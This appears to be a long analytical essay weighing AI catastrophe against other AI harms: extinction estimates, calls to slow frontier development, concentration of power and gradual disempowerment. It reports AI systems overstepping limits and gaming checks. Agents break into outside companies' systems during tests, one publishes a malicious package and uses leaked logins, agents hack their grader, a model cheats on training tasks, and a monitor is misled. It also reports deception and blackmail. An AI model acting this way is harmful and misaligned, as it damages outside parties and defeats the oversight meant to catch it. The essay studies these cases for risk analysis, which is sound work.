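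Supporters of the premise disagree about what the ordinary means are. Huang told CBS that companies should be held accountable under existing law before legislators write new rules for AI, although in June he had accepted that some regulation and safety standards were needed. According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, the original essay argues that new AI safety laws would be premature and misdirected. But Kapoor and Narayanan describe a kind of resilience that needs legislation, public money and cooperation between many agencies. They call the results so far underwhelming, and say the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent at this set of tasks". Their argument supports the claim that ordinary means could handle much of the danger, provided governments start paying for them.

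## The argument for putting catastrophe first

Executives who rank catastrophe first have set out their reasons at length. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words from January 2026, is the fullest statement by the head of an AI company. The argument has five premises, though he doesn't number them:

1. AI that is more capable than people at most tasks may arrive within years.
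2. Such systems could escape human control, or people could use them to cause mass harm.
3. Nobody could undo some of these outcomes.
4. Developers and governments can lower the odds by acting now.
5. An irreversible loss should outrank a recoverable one.

Huang denies the second premise, at least until 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute parts of the second and fourth because they think controlling AI is not very hard and restricting it would achieve little. The fifth is an ethical claim that no discovery about AI could settle.

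### Five risks

Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in about 2027 and act ten times as fast as everyone else. They represent what he calls *powerful AI*, a system that outperforms leading experts in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about.

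| Risk | What could happen | Main remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | AI systems act against humanity on aims of their own | Training that shapes a model's character; research into its inner workings; monitoring; disclosure laws |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or lone attacker gets expert help, above all with a biological weapon | Filters on models; screening of DNA orders; faster vaccines |
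| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI to dominate everyone else | Limits on chip exports; limits on how democracies use AI at home |
| Economic disruption | Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth | Better data on jobs; redistributive taxes |
| Indirect effects | Very fast change destabilises society | Few specific ones |

The essay also discusses economic disruption, which is close to Nadella's concern, so it covers more than the case for ranking catastrophe first. Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

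*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists four kinds of risk. These are misuse, misalignment, mistakes that neither the system nor its user intended, and structural risks, which arise from many parties' actions with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment that could significantly harm humanity.

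The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above California's threshold of 50 people and far below extinction, which OpenAI has discussed elsewhere, including in its 2023 announcement of a research team on superintelligence. All three companies describe misuse and loss of control in similar terms. Amodei writes more than the others about people using AI to seize power, and he includes AI companies among those who might do so.

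### How soon

In January Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. He relies partly on *scaling laws*, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. This trend is much better evidence about next year's model than about when steady improvement will produce a system that outperforms experts in most fields, because no system has yet reached that level.

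His other reason is that AI now helps to build AI, so each advance could speed up the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if systems could fully build their own successors, the risk of people losing control of them might rise.

Outsiders have had trouble checking how far the automation of research has gone. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools of the time had made them 19% slower.

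In November 2026 METR published a stronger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, with access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

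The estimate covers tasks with clear goals, which leaves out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking. Kwa, who works at METR, describes an extreme case in which half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding and nothing can replace that work. Even instant coding could then only double the researcher's output. Readers also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

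Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models, and said it had not yet observed that much acceleration from current ones. The first premise is only that very capable AI *may* arrive within years, and the evidence is strong enough to support that.

### Losing control

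Amodei takes a position between two views. The first is that AI systems do what their developers train them to do, so, like a robot vacuum cleaner, they have no source of rebellious impulses. He answers that developers "grow" models more than they build them, and that the resulting behavior has included deception, blackmail and cheating.

The opposite view is that capable AI will almost inevitably seek power. Money, access and influence help with nearly any goal, so a system that learns to pursue many goals will learn to acquire all three, and may eventually take them from people. Amodei thinks this argument rests on too many hidden assumptions, especially that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal. Researchers at Anthropic find that models are more like a collection of humanlike personalities absorbed from human writing.

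His own version relies less on theory. He argues that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, that some of these behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that the damage they can do grows with the models' abilities. In one laboratory experiment, Claude learned to cheat on its training tasks after being told not to, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began behaving badly in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude that it should cheat because this would help researchers find flaws in the tasks.

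Critics say that researchers provoke such behaviour with contrived situations. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain the same traps by accident, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. He also doubts that well-behaved AI systems would keep the others in check, because companies use similar methods and their models might fail in similar ways. These arguments make loss of control plausible, but they don't show how often a strange behaviour would become a persistent attempt to take over.

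### Misuse

People who want to kill at random rarely have the skill and patience to make a biological weapon, and people able to make one usually have years of training, a career and a lot to lose. Amodei's fear about misuse is that AI will supply the skill by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support staff talk a customer through a repair.

Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. How much that matters depends on the original likelihood. Tripling a one-in-a-hundred chance would be alarming, but a one-in-a-million chance would rise to only three in a million.

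The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people may want to attack with a pathogen even once they can. A pathogen may infect the attacker and is hard to aim, and most disturbed individuals are not suited to months of careful work. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as many people can carry one out, but that the risk becomes serious over millions of people and several years.

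Like Kapoor and Narayanan, he supports compulsory screening of orders for genetic material. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies fulfilled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. But he wants screening in addition to safeguards on models. He expects less from resilience than Kapoor and Narayanan do, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while a defence requires people to organise testing, vaccines and treatment quickly.

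### The break-ins of 2026

The most important new evidence about control comes from tests in which AI agents broke into real companies' computers. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), they attacked targets unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the system that graded them. The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage.

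Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on July 30 that it had found three incidents in which Claude entered outside organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each, Claude was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, where a model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

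The model that went furthest, Claude Mythos 5, registered an account with PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software for the Python programming language, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. Researchers had restarted the model from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model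 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Other companies had similar incidents. CNN reported one in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported another in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

Some security specialists draw a milder lesson. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the incidents mainly as containment failures that familiar security practice could prevent. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* adds that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have attacked anything without prompting. Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four cases. However, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate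 test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

The incidents are good evidence that current training can produce a system that continues a task despite strong signs that it is doing harm. They also show that developers may not notice in time. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as not real.

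These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task, hid what it did or coordinated with other agents. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, which makes that case more worrying. Amodei infers that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. That is reasonable, but misalignment may not stay the same as abilities grow. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. People could recover even from the internet takeover Amodei warns of, although its initial cost of hundreds of billions of dollars would count as severe under OpenAI's definition.

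### What nobody could undo

Extinction is permanent, so the third premise holds if AI could cause it or anything similar. The essay's clearest biological example is *mirror life*. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and organisms built from the opposite versions might be indigestible to everything that normally breaks down living matter. They could then spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life. In 2024 scientists estimated that mirror bacteria might be possible within one to a few decades. Amodei worries that an AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

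A dictatorship might also become permanent. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could do their work without refusing. Losing control of AI would be irreversible because a system able to outwit people could stop them from correcting it.

Most misuse and most economic disruption would not meet this standard, so the third premise covers only part of the danger.

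### What a probability can support

In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%, whether from misaligned models or misuse. That is broader than extinction, although news reports often treat the two as the same. *The Adolescence of Technology* gives no such figure and says that nothing in it is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood.

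Other executives' estimates range from Huang's zero to the 10% or 20% chance Musk gave in 2024 that AI would end humanity. Hassabis has declined to give a figure, saying only that the risk is not zero and probably not negligible.

None of these numbers is a measured frequency. Nobody could compare the forecasts after human extinction, and a safe century would be only weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 25% chance of catastrophe this century and another gives 0.1%. Their probabilities for a safe century are then 75% and 99.9%, so a safe century would favour the second forecaster by only about 4 to 3.

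Surveying many people doesn't solve the problem. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). When they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. They asked other respondents how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers evidently depend a good deal on the wording.

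Another method is to divide the catastrophe into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six conditions, assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. This makes disagreements easier to find, but the result is very sensitive to the estimates for each step. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 50% give 1.6%.

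Still, a personal probability is useful for checking whether someone's conclusions follow from their beliefs. In the earlier calculation, a five-year delay to a 10% rise in income was worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.45 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept that delay if it removes about a twentieth of the risk. If they put the risk at 1%, the delay would have to remove nearly half of it. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, reports a median of 0.38% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 among *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on other questions. At that probability, the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk, unless one also counts the lives lost.

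A high estimate of the risk does not show what would reduce it. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a throw of dice, and that the right choices could make it very small. If so, his earlier range is partly a forecast of how well companies like his own will behave.

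### The call to slow down

Amodei's proposals became stronger during 2026. In January he wanted governments to begin with disclosure laws, and said that much stronger action should wait for firmer evidence of imminent danger. By June he wanted outside testing of the most capable models and wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). He based this proposal on American aviation regulation.

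On 12 September he called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons, which were the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its successors. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

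1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

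Anthropic committed only to the first. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed that the pace should slow and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Google's leaders backed a slower pace too. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted endorsements from the four biggest laboratories within nine hours. The idea already had support among their staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an earlier statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

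None of this legally bound anyone to slow down. The promise of evaluators was the most definite, but the political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubted that it would achieve much. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing can still tell the public what is happening, provided the company's terms allow it.

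### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Donald Trump chose in 2024 to lead White House AI policy, asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents his question as exposing the companies.

Sacks is right that any company is free to slow down by itself. In August OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic postponed training its next model in November by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Companies are less free to slow down together, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei wanted a waiver from that law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's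 call to slow down*.

The usual answer to Sacks is that restraint by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader stopped for a year and a rival three months behind kept its pace, the rival would catch up after three months and then pass it, so the pause would delay AI progress by three months at most. If every American company stopped, the delay would be limited to their lead over China.

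This answer is also a problem for Amodei, who wants an extra year or two. That is longer than the lead he describes, so China would have to slow down too. The estimate may be slightly pessimistic, because followers learn from leaders and might progress more slowly if the leaders slowed, and limits on chip exports could lengthen the lead. But Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concludes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small will take many years.

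Lifland also modelled Anthropic's voluntary measures. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research would continue. The company is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, which would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. The model has wide uncertainty, but its results suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much time it gains.

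Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are large. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practice can make the risk small. Filters, screening and better training probably reduce some dangers, and Anthropic found that additional alignment training made its models reason with less bias. There is no comparable evidence yet for systems more capable than their makers.

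### Why irreversible loss might come first

One reason for the fifth premise is that people can learn from a loss they recover from. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is permanent and better information is expected, keeping the choice open has value in itself. A government that postpones a dam can still build it later, but it can't restore the valley after flooding it. The same reasoning favours delaying an AI system that might be uncontrollable, even for someone unsure how likely that is.

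Scale is a stronger reason than permanence to put catastrophe first, because trivial losses can be permanent too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated on similar grounds that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in colonizing space.

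Many people don't accept that merely possible people count for so much. Giving them full weight can also make a tiny chance of extinction outweigh any present suffering. But at odds like Amodei's, the case for putting catastrophe first doesn't depend on counting possible people, since a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. If AI could prevent a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

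Bostrom has since worked through this version of the problem in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He finds that, under many assumptions, even a high risk of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best course is to move quickly toward superintelligence and pause briefly before fully deploying it.

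## Concentration of power as a shared concern

Nadella and Amodei rank the dangers of AI differently, but both fear that it will concentrate power in too few hands. That concern fits either ranking. Extreme concentration is a distributional harm from the start, because a few people hold income and choices that everyone else lacks. If it were permanent, it could also be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, which includes inescapable dystopia.

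So far, concentrated power has never been permanent. Despots die, their heirs quarrel, armies change sides and rival countries overtake theirs. AI could remove some of these checks by replacing the soldiers who might refuse orders and the workers who might strike. But it would not obviously stop the AI's owners from quarrelling with one another, so anyone who claims that concentrated power would last forever has to explain why.

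### Wealth, models and government

Wealth, control over the most capable models and political power can each become concentrated without the others.

John D. Rockefeller was very rich but did not control the government. Amodei puts Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of American GDP, yet in 1911 the Supreme Court broke up his company, Standard Oil. In the Soviet Union, incomes were fairly equal by American standards, but a committee of a dozen or so men decided nearly everything. Control over AI models was also separate from wealth in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI dismissed Altman. The board's independent directors held no shares in the company. Altman returned within five days because staff threatened to leave and investors objected.

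A remedy for one kind of concentration can leave other kinds unchanged. For example, payments from a public fund share wealth but don't give anyone a say over which models a company releases. Company leaders have raised four main versions of the concern, which differ in what is being concentrated.

| Version | What concentrates | Who loses | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadella | Profit and know-how, in a few model makers | Other companies and their industries | Cheaper models that customers control and can switch between |
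| OpenAI | Income, among the owners of AI and automated businesses | People who live on wages | A public wealth fund, taxes on capital, wide access to AI |
| Amodei | Fortunes large enough to steer a government | Citizens whose work the economy no longer needs | Progressive taxes and giving |
| Zuckerberg | Control of superintelligence, in a few institutions or one AI | Individuals | A personal AI agent for everyone |

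### Spreading the money

Nadella worries mainly about companies. His essay "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", posted on 14 June 2026, drew more than 28 million views, according to International Business Times UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Nadella warns in it about companies handing their know-how to model makers. This would apply, for instance, to an insurer whose claims handlers know from experience which claims to question. He compared the danger to early globalization, when outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies even though "the GDP numbers looked fine on the surface", as The American Bazaar (2026) quotes him.

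Nadella had been calmer a year earlier. In March 2025, according to The Decoder, he thought models were becoming commodities and that the real value lay in the products around them. His remedy still follows that view. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella criticises the concentration of AI power*, he favours low-cost models and products such as Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, where users can choose among providers.

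Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, agrees that businesses should be able to switch models easily. But Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, profits whichever model they use, so Sofi wants customers to be able to move between clouds too. Otherwise they could stop depending on a model maker but still depend on Microsoft. Nadella's remedy also wouldn't do much for employees, because an insurer that kept its know-how could still dismiss the claims handlers who supplied it.

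OpenAI gives those employees more attention. On 6 April 2026 it published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals for governments preparing for superintelligence. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning behind the central one: as machines replace labour, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own them. Accounts by The Decoder, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) and the website corsummit describe these main mechanisms:

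- **A Public Wealth Fund.** National managers would invest in AI companies and other businesses, and every citizen would have a stake, including people who own no shares. AI companies would supply part of the starting money.
- **A shift in taxation.** Governments would rely less on taxing wages and payrolls, and more on corporate income, capital gains and automated labour.
- **A right to AI.** Governments would treat access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity.
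- **Support through the transition.** This includes fast-response safety nets, faster expansion of the electricity grid, and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay.

Amodei imagines AI and related companies worth about $30 trillion. If the fund owned a tenth of them, it would hold $3 trillion, or about $8,800 for each of 340 million Americans. At a 4% return, it would pay each of them about $350 a year. To pay $20,000 a year, it would need $170 trillion, more than five times the value of all those companies. So for a long time the fund could only supplement wages, and most of the redistribution would have to come from taxes. The fund would also pay nothing to people outside the United States.

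Critics say that OpenAI proposes rules in principle but avoids specific ones. Tech Policy Press compares OpenAI's 2026 paper with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that called for incident reports, whistleblower protections, a public computing cluster and outside audits of the most capable models. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did. The paper proposes auditing, incident reporting and broader access to AI. A sympathetic explanation is that OpenAI objected to a single state making the rules. The company calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" on the web page that introduces them, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

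The criticism is stronger for the safety proposals than for the economic ones. A tax would bind OpenAI as soon as Congress passed it, but OpenAI could agree to outside audits by contract, without a law. It could also give shares to a public fund that way.

### Wealth and democracy

Amodei is more concerned with politics. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population. People who can strike or stop paying taxes have some power over their government even between elections. If AI did the work instead, a small group could control policy through its wealth while elections continued as before. He distinguishes this from job loss, since people could keep a decent income and still lose their leverage.

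He thinks it may already be starting. In January 2026 he put Musk's fortune at roughly $700 billion, which is more than 2% of American GDP (about $600 billion), before most of AI's economic effects had arrived. He expects that AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions. He also thinks data centres now account for so much American growth that technology companies and the government depend too much on each other, which makes the companies reluctant to criticise the government. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in his industry, "almost by accident".

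He proposes progressive taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and a revival of large-scale giving, and he regards both as ways to gain time. He warns billionaires that if they oppose a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He and his co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

Both remedies have a weakness that follows from his own diagnosis. Giving shrinks a fortune, but the donor still chooses what it pays for. A tax has to come early, before the very rich control the government. *Position* (2026), a paper that advocates taxing AI by the token, makes the same point about timing. It compares a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, which has little reason to look after its people.

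The paper overstates the comparison when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries are prosperous by world standards. Their example suggests that a government with a large income of its own can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which lends some support to building the institutions before the money arrives.

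### Spreading control

In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg described others in the industry as wanting to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave humanity on "a dole of its output". He rejected this approach and proposed giving everyone a personal superintelligence that pursues its owner's goals.

He developed the argument in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but that if everybody had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He applies the same reasoning to hacking, business and AI itself, and concludes that safety comes from many agents checking one another. He thinks that trying to build a single benevolent superintelligence would fail because people's values conflict.

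But people with equal access to an AI lawyer could still get unequal legal help. Meta plans to offer free versions and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could buy far more of it for a case than a poor one could.

Zuckerberg also concedes that an AI that improves itself might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from the same electricity, and so outweigh everyone else's AI combined. He answers that people should direct the significant majority of intelligence, which requires companies to commit most of their computing power to people's own goals. But if the gain is 100-fold, a majority of the computing power is not enough. A self-improving system that had 10 of every 100 units of computing power would have the equivalent of 1,000 units, against 90 for everyone else. To keep a majority of intelligence, people would have to hold the system below about 1% of total computing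 power or get the same improvement for their own agents.

Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models prevent power from concentrating, but the 2025 letter said Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Fortune (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might release less. In August 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta would "resume" open releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was openly releasing a model called Muse Glimmer, with a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 to follow within weeks, and was starting a $1 billion fund for communities near its data centres.

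Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models, and wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. This approval power constrains him in ordinary circumstances, but it might not in a serious dispute, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes and could replace the directors.

Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that "access is not power", since a person whose agent comes from a giant platform doesn't control the platform. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about open models but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. According to PPC Land, Zuckerberg's essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never mentions advertising, which supplies nearly all of Meta's income. If advertisers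 pay for the free agent, it is unclear whether the agent will serve the user's goals or the advertisers' when the user asks what to buy.

### Losing influence without a sudden disaster

Concentrated wealth could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways such a catastrophe could happen. On the *decisive* route, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects. On the *accumulative* route, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

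The paper's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments can't coordinate a response because nobody believes them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this account, inequality helps cause the catastrophe, so a policy that reduced inequality would also reduce existential risk.

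The accumulative route explains how a collapse might become global better than it explains why it would be permanent. Humanity has recovered from the collapse of past civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how far a shock can travel, but the world also recovered from it, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and knowledge.

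Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs no collapse at all. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it. As AI replaces people, that dependence weakens:

1. AI does more jobs better and more cheaply. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to those that don't.
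2. Wages become a smaller share of income, so what households want has less effect on what the economy produces.
3. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits, and lose less by neglecting schools or ignoring voters.
4. AI takes over much of administration, policing and the drafting of laws. There are fewer officials who could refuse an order, and citizens struggle to understand the rules.
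5. AI supplies much of people's news, entertainment and companionship, which may make it harder for them to recognise a shared grievance and organise.
6. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and opinion, which speeds up the other changes.

People as a whole could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions, so solving alignment for individual systems would not be enough to prevent this.

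The process may start before AI replaces anybody. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win business while their human members let the assistants' values shape the work, the work could drift away from what people want, even though it is still credited to humans.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to unaffordable necessities.

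This is a problem for the remedies that companies propose. If citizens live on state payments, the state gains leverage over them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden from the economy to politics. OpenAI's fund would have that effect unless something protected the payments from whoever was in power. Owning shares may not be enough for citizens to keep their power either. England's landed aristocracy was very rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

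Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories treat people as onlookers. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that makes matters better, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and in its 2023 strike the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

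Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt and think that AI-equipped security forces could prevent it. Their point applies mainly to the later steps. Early on, people still have their jobs and votes, so resistance would be most effective before the harm was obvious. Some people would very likely resist, but they could fail. The machine-breakers are a discouraging precedent, since the British government sent soldiers against them and the machines stayed.

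People can also have political power without being economically useful. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. A defender of the theory can answer that pensioners vote in countries that still depend on their children's labour and taxes. No country has yet had an economy that didn't need most of its voters, so the evidence on either side is indirect.

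A further objection is that somebody will own the AI-run businesses, so people would still steer the economy, though fewer of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push even owners into handing their decisions to AI. If it didn't, a small group of people would rule.

### A comfortable world with few owners

Suppose 10,000 people own nearly everything, including the AI that runs the economy and the police. The other 8 billion each get $60,000 a year, good medical care and plenty of free time. Elections continue but never affect the owners' holdings, and the arrangement is stable.

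Such generosity could become cheap if the world economy grows fast enough. Paying everyone in the world $60,000 a year would cost $480 trillion, about four times what the world now produces. Amodei thinks growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible. At 15%, the payments would take about a quarter of world output after 20 years and less than 2% after 40.

Nobody has died, so this is neither extinction nor a catastrophe under SB 53. It doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative route either, because nothing collapses. Most people have lost their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but humanity as a whole has not, as long as the owners really make the decisions.

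*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows why this case is hard to classify. It rates human influence over civilisation from 0 to 1 but does not specify how that influence is distributed among people. The score is about one in 800,000 if it is an average in which each owner counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, but it is 1 if it measures whether any humans are in charge.

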